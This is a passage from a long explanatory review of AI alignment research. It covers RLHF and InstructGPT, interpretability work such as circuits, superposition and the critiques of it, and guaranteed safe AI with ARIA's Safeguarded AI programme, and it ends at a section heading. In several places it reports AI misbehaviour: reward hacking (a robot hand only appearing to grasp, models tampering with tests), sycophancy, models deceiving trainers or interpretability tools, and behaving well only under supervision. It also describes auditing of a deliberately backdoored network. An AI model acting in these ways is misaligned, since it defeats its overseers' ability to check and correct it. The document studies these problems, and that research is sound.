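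They tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a real score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned most of them to some degree, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training with human feedback worked better than training the researchers' chosen algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. These results are encouraging but rough, since the researchers ran each experiment with human feedback only once.

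In the most striking result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. This task had no real score to compare the result with. Feedback was generally cheap. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

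Feedback has to continue while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what makes play good, and the agent reached situations that the early comparisons didn't cover.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

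OpenAI then spent several years adapting the method to language models. GPT-3, its largest model at the time, could continue any text but often failed to do what a user asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

| Stage | What people supply | Prompts | What the stage trains |
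|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Good answers, written out | about 13,000 | GPT-3, to imitate the answers |
| Comparisons | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to the same prompt | 33,000 | The reward model |
| Reinforcement | Nothing new | 31,000 | The imitating model, to earn more reward |

Ranking saves labour because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learns from these comparisons with the same formula as before, except that each $R$ is now the model's score for a whole answer.

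Reinforcement then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$E\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E\bigl[\log \pi(z)\bigr].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities of the imitating model it started from. The term with $\beta$ penalizes moving away from $\pi_0$. Without it, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. The last term rewards the model for still predicting $z$, ordinary text from GPT-3's original training.

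Without that last term, the best possible $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two answers start out equally likely, one that scores 0.2 higher ends up about seven times as likely as the other. An answer that the original model would almost never give needs a much higher score than the others to become common. RLHF in this form therefore mostly changes which of its possible answers a model gives, and adds little to its knowledge.

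The effect on users was still large. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on their tests of social bias.

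Most of the contractors who judged the models had also produced the training data, so the researchers recruited others who had not. This second group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first. But contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and the paper says the models were aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group of people rather than to human values. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful, but in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers cared about most.

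### Why developers adopted it

RLHF is the clearest case of alignment research that changed how companies build AI. It had an alignment tax at first, meaning that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The $\gamma$ term removed most of that loss without making the contractors like the answers less. Developers could then add a cheap training stage, without changing the expensive first one, and get a model customers preferred.

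OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained with the same general method, in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Developers could want this result without caring about alignment, so the spread of RLHF is weak evidence that they would adopt a safety method that makes their products worse. It is better evidence that they will quickly adopt a safety method if it fits into their existing process and is profitable.

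### Whether it did more for capabilities than for safety

This commercial success raised the question of whether RLHF had mainly sped up the race. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had never considered RLHF a complete solution. He saw it as a step towards methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge evaluate claims the judge couldn't check alone. Those methods also depend on learning from scarce human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical.

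He thought the commercial effect was small, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubted this. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in AI investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built on a stronger model than the original GPT-3. They disagreed less than it seemed, because the commenter was counting $200–500 billion of total investment, of which $10 billion is only 2–5%. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT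 had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, and the commenter thought 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses, and they cover the whole product rather than RLHF alone.

Much of this depends on how much worse a chatbot would be without RLHF. Christiano cited comparisons between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which he said showed a real but modest difference. Only the second used a reward model, but OpenAI had trained the first on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it too had learned from human feedback. The InstructGPT experiment is a cleaner comparison. The contractors preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73% of the time. That is a bigger gap than "nearly as well" suggests, though people may consistently prefer an answer that is only slightly better.

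The commenter's own evidence was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in February 2023 for hostile conversations with users. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product. Others replied that Microsoft might simply have used poor data, and that Sydney's ability to search the web gave users more ways to provoke it. An average preference score may also miss what matters most to a company, which is how badly a chatbot behaves when people try to make it misbehave.

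Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it made AI more powerful. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harm of an earlier product against the benefit of an earlier start on the next problem.

That is the right comparison, but Christiano admits that he had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on a medium-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. I don't think this means the early work did net harm, since it also taught people how to turn an alignment idea into a working system, but it did less for safety than he had planned.

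### Whether it addresses the hardest problem

RLHF rewards what a person approves of, which is not always what the person would want if they knew more. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a list of objections on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a robot hand from the 2017 research that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. The list also includes sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's opinions because people reward agreement. Better feedback can fix such cases if somebody notices them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that this will stop working once models are superhuman, because people won't be able to supervise them reliably.

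Soares made a more basic objection in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work well far outside its training situations but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, and for a long time human desires served that end well enough. Then people became capable enough to invent birth control, and their desires no longer reliably led to having more children. In the preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that working out how to aim a very capable AI at any goal seems harder than choosing the goal.

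Soares then went through other researchers' plans in imaginary conversations, warning that he might be misrepresenting them. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a system aimed at making diamonds as it goes through the sharp left turn, and that truth is a much harder target to define. Another plan was to train a second network to report what the first one has learned. He expected the first network to develop concepts that the second could not read, just when the reports mattered most. If the second network became capable enough to keep up, people would have to find a way to keep it honest too.

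The conversations also contain two of the better answers to Soares. In his conversation with Soares, Vivek Hebbar suggested that if people can judge outcomes well, every training step teaches an AI something about what they value as well as how to get things done, so the two should improve together. Soares replied that many abilities will come from outside training, just as most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. The other answer, which Soares attributed to people with views like those of Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, is that natural selection involved no deliberate effort to make humans care about having descendants. On this view, developers can look for misaligned behaviour and train against it, and a modest amount of cleverness might be enough. Soares thought this amounted to hoping for the best unless someone could name the clever idea.

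In a 2023 essay, Christiano responded to the wider claim that the whole approach cannot work. He wrote that nearly all the arguments for failure apply only to systems above human level, and that nobody knows how far above. A system a little better than people might already do much of the remaining alignment research. He also considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made such deception plausible but could not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

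Both men could be right, because RLHF may be good enough for models that people can still supervise and fail on much stronger ones. In that case, its value depends on what people do before the stronger models arrive. Success with today's models cannot settle the disagreement, because Soares also expects alignment to look fine before the turn. His argument would be more persuasive if it explained why the turn has to be sharp, since a gradual one would give developers failures to learn from.

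### What developers still use in 2026

Developers still use all three stages of InstructGPT's training. The largest change is in the scoring. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which a model, guided by a written list of principles, makes many of the comparisons that people used to make. This lets developers collect far more feedback, but the model being trained can pick up the judging model's blind spots.

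For mathematics and programming, developers now also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model how much this method can improve a model's reasoning. The checks don't depend on a reward model's prediction of what people prefer, so the model being trained can't raise its score by flattering people, though it can still do so by tampering with the tests. Christiano and his colleagues had turned to human feedback in 2017 because simple hand-written scoring rules often reward the wrong thing, and automatic checks bring back part of that problem.

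Developers have also added safeguards around the trained model, including the alignment evaluations and tool-use monitoring that OpenAI applies to GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers compute rewards from a network's internal activity as well as its output.

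## The case that interpretability would change how AI is designed, 2019 to 2023

RLHF changes how a model behaves, but it doesn't reveal what the model has learned. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team in 2019, thought finding this out could change how the whole field builds AI. He had not published the argument, so Evan Hubinger set it down in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation, but Olah commented underneath that it was "pretty accurate".

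### Four uses for seeing inside a network

Olah ranked auditing highest among the benefits of interpretability. Before releasing a model, developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and try again. His team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Ordinary testing might miss this fault because it appears only in an unusual kind of picture. Hubinger noted that auditing would be much less reliable against a model that was trying to deceive the tools.

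Next came deliberate design. Developers who understood why a network works could also tell where it is likely to fail.

Olah expected deliberate design to change people's standards too. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see no reason to worry about building a bigger one. After watching an engineer analyse the forces on a bridge, the same person would be alarmed by a bridge that nobody had analysed. Similarly, developers who got used to understanding part of every model would start to be bothered by the part they didn't understand.

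The third benefit was feedback on a model's process. RLHF rewards good answers, but a developer who could see how a model reached an answer could also reward good reasoning, as a maths teacher gives marks for working. Olah and his colleagues had already warned that training a model until its internal activity looks right may only teach it to fool the people looking. Goodfire has had to deal with this problem in its later work on training.

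Olah's last idea was to use AI as a microscope instead of as an agent that acts in the world. A *microscope AI* would only learn to predict data, and people would then look inside it to study what it had learned and decide for themselves what to do. Google Translate, for example, produces translations, but a microscope version would let a linguist study everything the network had learned about the languages. Olah credited his colleague Nick Cammarata with the name.

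He doubted that microscopes could compete. He mostly agreed with the writer Gwern, who argued in a well-known essay that agents will outperform AI systems that are only tools, so he placed most of his hopes in the other benefits. Microscopes might still be practical for a while if one group of developers had a large enough lead to use a slower method.

Daniel Filan suggested Go as a test of the idea when he reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had changed their opening moves after watching them play. But Filan knew of no Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside such a program. He also wanted to know how often the auditors had won their game, since Olah's team had not published a score.

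### Whether powerful networks would stay readable

All four benefits depend on people being able to understand a large network. Olah compared the task to recovering readable source code from a finished program. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be readable and faithful to the network. In the comments, his colleague Gabriel Goh gave a working definition of "faithful": the code should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy.

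Olah thought that networks become easier to read at some stages of growth and harder at others, and he drew the relationship as a curve with two peaks.

| Type of model | How readable | Olah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a straight line fitted to data | Very | It has only a few numbers, each with an obvious meaning |
| A weak neural network | Much less | It has no room for the concepts it needs, so it relies on confused substitutes |
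| A stronger network, up to about human level | Increasingly | Its concepts become crisp and similar to human ones |
| A network well above human level | Decreasingly | Its concepts are still crisp but unfamiliar to people |

If the curve is right, interpretability will work best around the time AI reaches human level. Hubinger thought the final decline might not happen if people had AI systems to help them interpret models.

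The evidence for the curve was thin. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet, but both were far below human level in most respects. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be simple and still be hard to find. People understand each other's concepts easily, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring of a brain.

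### Reading one circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims, which it called speculative, based on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. The first was that networks consist of understandable *features*, such as a detector for floppy ears. The second was that the weights between features form *circuits*, which people can read as small algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

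A circuit for detecting curves shows how the method works. Each neuron in InceptionV1 multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by its weights and adds up the results. If the total is negative, it outputs zero:

$$a = \max\Bigl(0,\; b + \sum_{i}\sum_{p} w_{i,p}\,a_{i,p}\Bigr).$$

Here $a_{i,p}$ is the output of earlier neuron $i$ at position $p$ in the picture, $w_{i,p}$ is the weight on it, and $b$ is a constant.

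One family of neurons responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. Much of their input comes from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights connecting a crude detector to one of these neurons form a five-by-five grid. When the two detectors respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, and the weights around them are slightly negative or zero. The later neuron therefore responds to a longer curve when the crude detector finds a short piece of curve running in the right direction at each point along it. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

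In an invented example, the path covers five positions with weights of 0.4, and $b$ is zero. A matching curve makes the crude detector output 1 at all five positions, so the neuron outputs 2. A curve that bends the opposite way activates the opposite detector, whose weights are −0.4, so the total is −2 and the neuron outputs zero.

The researchers checked this reading in seven ways. For example, they generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they slowly rotated a picture, one neuron's response faded as the response of the next in the family grew. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original.

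Other neurons were much harder to interpret. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no relevant feature. If two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues traced one such mixture to a clean car detector, which responded to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

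They called this *superposition*, and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish which of the two a mixed signal represents. A layer of $n$ neurons has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. Researchers later developed sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate the mixed features.

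*Zoom In* is good evidence that some circuits are readable, but weaker evidence for the other claims. The researchers called their evidence for similarity between networks anecdotal, although the follow-up article *Curve Detectors* reports that they had found curve detectors in every vision model they examined in detail. Filan didn't expect people to be able to keep inspecting weights and neurons by hand as networks grew.

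### The journal Distill

Olah also wanted to change what machine learning researchers get credit for. Universities hired and promoted people for papers that beat benchmark records, which a careful explanation of an existing network does not do. He thought interpretability could still attract some researchers because it had many easy discoveries left and did not require enormous computers. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits in living things.

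For everyone else, he had helped to found Distill, an online journal for explanations, visualisations and interactive diagrams. It had the formal features of an academic journal so that authors could count their articles as real publications. According to Distill (2018), the journal had more than a million readers by August 2018, and its papers averaged 23 citations each.

In July 2021 Distill's editors suspended the journal for a year and warned that the break might become permanent. They have not announced a return. They explained in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed in the plan behind the journal. In their view, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and the journal did not impress conservative ones. The main obstacle for authors was the work involved. The editors, all volunteers, had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early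 article, and several had burned out.

Distill tried to give researchers prestige for work that was still slow and brought in no money. Its failure doesn't show that researchers would ignore interpretability if it helped them get something they already wanted.

### Giving the industry what it already wants

Ruthenis (2022), in *Reshaping the AI Industry*, doubted that the whole industry would adopt a method that made training 10% more expensive, even if it solved alignment. Companies and their researchers want measurable results, problems they can divide among many people, and profit, and most alignment research offered none of these. He therefore proposed looking for research that offers all three and also makes AI safer, because developers would then build the results into every major model without persuasion. His main candidate was mechanistic interpretability, partly because many people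 can study separate circuits at the same time.

Research that the industry wants will often make AI more powerful. Olah considered this worry in 2019 and thought his plan was a good bet. He argued that if designers who understand their networks can beat automatic trial and error, AI will advance faster, but the field will also move to deliberate design. If they can't, AI won't advance any faster, and auditing will still be useful. He added that trial and error was such a "formidable" competitor that interpretability would help safety well before it sped up AI progress. One reader of Hubinger's post worried about a case in between, where people understand enough to build a stronger AI but not enough to align it.

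*Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of posts on how to bring many more machine learning researchers into safety, has a stricter rule that safety research should have "minimal capabilities externalities". The rule is stricter because a safety project that also makes AI slightly more powerful does little harm if three people work on it, but might do a lot if it becomes a standard topic for thousands.

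Ruthenis thought a research project should be compared with what the same researcher would otherwise do. In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company advances capabilities by 10 units an hour. If she moves to interpretability, she advances capabilities by 8 units an hour and alignment by 1. The strict rule counts the 8 units against her new project. Ruthenis would welcome the move, because the world gets 2 fewer units of capabilities and 1 more of alignment an hour.

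The answer changes if the person who moves is a student who would otherwise have worked on pure theory, since capabilities then advance by 8 units more. Ruthenis was not very concerned about this case, because the safety field was so small that its effect on capabilities would be negligible. He used an estimate of 49 other AI researchers for every safety researcher. If 40% of those other researchers switched to work that advanced alignment at a twentieth of a specialist's rate, total progress on alignment would about double.

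He would even have liked to find a topic that advanced capabilities slightly more than the industry's current work, because researchers would then choose it for their own reasons. Such a topic fails his own test, so its benefit for alignment would have to outweigh the acceleration. His test is also easier to abuse than the strict rule, because nobody can observe what a researcher would have done instead, and anyone who wants to do commercially exciting work can claim that the alternative was worse. But the strict rule would probably have excluded RLHF, the alignment method that developers have adopted most widely.

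In the comments on the essay, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported part of Ruthenis's case. He thought machine learning researchers underrated methods such as debate, even as ordinary, useful research. He attributed this to poor marketing, a lack of benchmarks and datasets, the need for human subjects, and the cost of computing. Safety researchers could address most of these problems. An anonymous commenter added that a doctoral student needs a publishable result within a year or two, and that no topic in AI safety reliably offered one.

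John Wentworth disagreed with the essay's larger claim that getting the industry to take AI risk seriously is both necessary and sufficient for survival. He argued that it isn't sufficient because somebody would still have to solve alignment before computing became so cheap that a hacker could build a dangerous AI in a basement. He didn't think it was necessary either, because any group able to solve the hard parts of alignment would understand intelligence so well that it would also be far ahead of the industry in capabilities.

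Ruthenis replied that he had meant sufficient for today's safety community, which could leave the remaining work to a reformed industry. He agreed that progress on alignment helps capabilities, but he expected research that ignores alignment to advance them faster, at least until AI is already dangerous. Companies have since built the strongest models without solving alignment, which fits what Ruthenis expected. It doesn't refute Wentworth, because he was describing a group that had solved the hard parts, and no such group exists.

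### Segerie's objections

By 2023 interpretability had become very popular among people entering the field. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, had steered many students towards it and regretted doing so. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argued that whatever one wants to achieve with interpretability is probably better achieved without it.

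He complained that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain things people had already discovered by other means. For example, language models contain *induction heads*, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Their appearance during training coincides with a sudden improvement in the model, but researchers noticed the improvement by measuring the model's errors, not by looking inside it.

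Richard Ngo answered that this is the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. Segerie replied that the same defence would work for any research. Segerie was right about the analogy, but Ngo also argued more specifically that interpretability seemed the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described a possible use in debates between AI systems, where each system could criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its statements. Shah admitted that it was unclear how much this would add to cross-examination.

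Segerie was especially confident that nobody could use interpretability to catch a deceptive model. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. The model might also have no plan for interpretability to find. It might behave well only because someone is supervising it, without having planned what to do when nobody is, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

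Segerie preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English, so that people could read their thoughts. He thought there was about a 60% chance that this would be possible, and in a later review of his post he judged that events had mostly proved him right. He also conceded in the review that "out of reach" had become slightly too strong. Hubinger, in the discussion of the post, thought the alternatives to interpretability were even harder, because a model doesn't have to write down its deception in a form people can read.

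Segerie also criticised "enumerative safety", the plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. A model with a gun detector may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. A model also needs some concept of lying to spot other people's lies. Danger depends on how features work together, so a complete list might not reveal it. Abram Demski agreed with this objection but saw it as a reason to do better interpretability research. One example was finding the part of a network that represents its goal and changing it, an idea Segerie himself had called promising.

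Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, estimated that a complete explanation of a model with a trillion weights would fill at least 200,000 pages. A model built only from the parts people understood would also have to work as well as one trained with 90% of the original's computing power. By his estimate, the research on curve detectors had explained about half of the relevant performance. That probably corresponded to well under 10% of the computing power used in training, because the last improvements in performance take by far the most training. Even the field's best-known circuit was therefore far from meeting Goh's standard of a perfect replacement.

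Segerie argued against microscope AI on the grounds that a search engine can find facts that are already recorded, while discovering new ones usually takes experiments, which require an agent. That leaves patterns hidden in existing data, and he doubted that people could extract these from a network's weights. He cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero in which researchers had found only concepts that chess players already knew.

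This evidence soon weakened. In his review, Segerie praised a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, who found new concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. Filan had looked for this kind of success in Go and not found it. But Segerie still expected future AI systems to explain such ideas directly, and AlphaZero is an agent, so it isn't a microscope in Olah's sense.

Segerie also thought interpretability might do harm, because partial understanding could give people a false sense of control. Olah's bridge analogy implies the opposite, that partial understanding makes people worry more about the rest. Segerie partly agreed with Olah, since he thought interpretability was best used in outreach, to show people how little anyone knows about these systems. However, his review also mentions a policy memo that dismissed AI safety concerns on the grounds that researchers had solved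 mechanistic interpretability. This is only one case, but it suggests that incomplete results can reassure people who don't know how incomplete they are.

His other worry was that any useful discovery would also help people build stronger AI, so researchers could not safely publish it. He later decided he had been wrong, because interpretability had not significantly boosted capabilities.

Part of the critique was that too many people were choosing to work on interpretability. At ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about it. The person who had run the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, not to advance the field, but Ngo agreed that the criticism was probably right. Segerie wanted more of these people to work on governance, pointing out that people understand nuclear weapons completely and are still in danger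 from them.

Shah pointed out that many of these arguments would count equally against any other attempt to build aligned models. Segerie agreed. He thought most alignment research mattered less than governance, and had chosen interpretability as a narrower target. His points about nuclear weapons and governance therefore give no reason to prefer another kind of alignment research, but his claim that simpler methods do the same jobs better does, and researchers can test it. When he reviewed the post more than a year later, he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but he still could not name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

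## Designs meant to be safe from the start, 2022 to 2026

Some researchers want to build a different kind of AI system, whose safety depends less on people understanding its internal workings. Two such proposals have attracted substantial government money. In *guaranteed safe AI*, a system may act only if there is a proven, or at least calculated, limit on the harm it could do. *Scientist AI* would estimate what is true and have no goals to act on. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and deep learning pioneer, has worked on both.

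### A proof before the system acts

David Dalrymple, who publishes as "davidad", proposed the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. He wanted to divide up work that people might otherwise hand to one powerful agent. AI systems would help people build a mathematical model of the world and decide which outcomes to forbid. Another system would search for plans inside that model. People would carry out a plan only if there was a proof that its chance of leading to a forbidden outcome was low enough. They could also inspect everything passed between the parts.

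*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and fourteen others, describes a family of such designs in which a guaranteed safe system needs three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in that model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

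Researchers who proposed these designs thought testing alone could never give enough confidence that an AI system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing works better for a self-driving car. They write that if a car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This overstates what the test shows, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing it. The result also no longer holds if other drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

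The proposed model for a better approach is civil engineering. About 25% of the bridges Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory, the figure fell below 0.4%.

### From a specification to a certificate

An invented example shows how the three parts fit together. A neural network controls the pump that drains a water tank. The specification is the owner's requirement that the chance of an overflow within a year be below one in a million.

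The world model describes the water level $x$, in whole centimetres above the normal mark. The tank overflows at $x = 20$. While the pump runs, there is at most a 20% chance each minute that a surge raises the level by 1 cm. Otherwise the level falls by 1 cm, or stays at the normal mark if it is already there.

The verifier has to confirm that the network switches the pump on at each of the 20 levels from 0 to 19. It then has to limit the chance of an overflow over 525,600 minutes, and it can't examine every way a year might go. Instead it uses a score, $V(x) = 4^x$, which grows steeply as the water rises. At any level from 1 to 19, the average score a minute later is at most

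$$0.2 \cdot 4^{x+1} + 0.8 \cdot 4^{x-1} = 4^x,$$

so the score doesn't grow on average. At the normal mark the score is 1, and a minute later it averages at most 1.6. The expected score therefore rises by no more than 0.6 a minute, whereas an overflow would require a score of $4^{20}$, about 1.1 trillion. Doob's inequality, a standard theorem in probability, then gives

$$P(\text{overflow within } T \text{ minutes}) \le \frac{1 + 0.6\,T}{4^{20}}.$$

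Over a year, this comes to about one in 3.5 million, which meets the specification. The formula for $V$ is the certificate. Finding it takes some ingenuity, but anyone can check it with a little arithmetic.

A real controller reads continuous measurements, so nobody can check its situations one at a time. Researchers instead train a second network to act as $V$ and use a checking program to look for places where it fails. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme she directs, Nora Ammann explains that such "neural certificates" are appealing because an untrusted AI system can do the difficult search for a proof, and a small, trusted program will check the result.

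The certificate depends on the world model's 20% chance of a surge. If the true chance is 30%, the best limit of this kind is about one in 110. If leaves block the drain and the water rises every minute, the tank overflows in 20 minutes. In both cases the proof is correct, but the model doesn't match the tank.

### Where the proof meets an open world

Andrew Dickson's central argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) was that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world holds only as far as the symbols match it. Many of the threats people fear most involve cells, bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. Dickson didn't expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles in time. He also pointed out that machines wear out and people tamper with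 them, so a certificate would require continuing physical inspection.

For example, a verifier could prove that a DNA printer's software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that the printer can't make anything that would start an epidemic, the verifier would need to know how every possible sequence behaves in a human body.

All three parts become harder when the system is a general assistant instead of a pump.

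| Part | Water tank | Assistant that handles a company's email |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How often surges raise the water | How staff, customers and criminals respond to anything the assistant writes |
| Safety specification | The level stays below 20 cm | No message contributes to serious harm |
| Verifier | Checks 20 levels | Checks every email the assistant might receive |

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token messages. Writing the specification is no easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "causes" are difficult to define formally. They suggest that developers could use several specifications at once or learn them from data. But a specification learned from people could have the same faults as a reward model, and the verifier would then prove that the system satisfies a faulty specification.

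Proponents have a good answer to part of Dickson's argument. They claim to prove things only about a model of the world, and the model can be crude as long as its errors overstate the danger. The tank's certificate covers any chance of a surge up to 20%, so nobody has to know the exact figure. Ammann also wants monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicts. Under the model, the chance that the water rises ten minutes in a row from any given starting point is one in ten million. If that happens, a monitor can treat it as a sign that something is wrong and open an emergency valve while there is still time.

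This should work for pumps, power grids and much other machinery. It doesn't work for the email assistant, because almost any sentence might lead someone to cause harm. A model that overestimates danger would block everything the assistant tried to write, and a more permissive model would require the detailed knowledge of people that Dickson says nobody has.

The definition of a guarantee is also rather broad. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a formal proof or a reliable limit on the probability of harm, but also an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct only as computing power grows. An estimate is much easier to get for a general-purpose system, but it is closer to the kind of evidence they consider inadequate, since nobody knows how far off it is at any given moment.

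### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most capable AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do.

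The programme covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA has since cancelled the machine learning area and moved the £18 million for fine-tuning models to the mathematical tools area. Ammann writes that ARIA moved the money because AI was progressing quickly. She also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

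The new aim is to build an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Cybersecurity comes first, because formal proof has already worked there. In an American military research programme, attackers tried for a long time to break into systems built on seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. One of those systems was a helicopter with people on board. But such proofs have been extremely laborious. The one for seL4 took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. If AI agents can do most of that work, developers could verify far more of the software that hospitals and power stations depend on.

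By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some for applications. One team it funds is working with industrial partners on the supply of medicines. ARIA expects to support only a few more projects and may make no awards in some rounds. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann describes in detail what the tools should do, but reports no results from them yet.

The revised programme could do a lot of good, though it no longer tries to change how developers build AI. Its method is attractive because a proof that a program is correct holds even if a deceptive model wrote the program, but the proof does not make the model safer. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most capable models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". She also expects people to focus their checking on the specifications, where a mistake would now do the most damage. No developer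 has built a general-purpose model at frontier scale with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

### A system that explains instead of imitating

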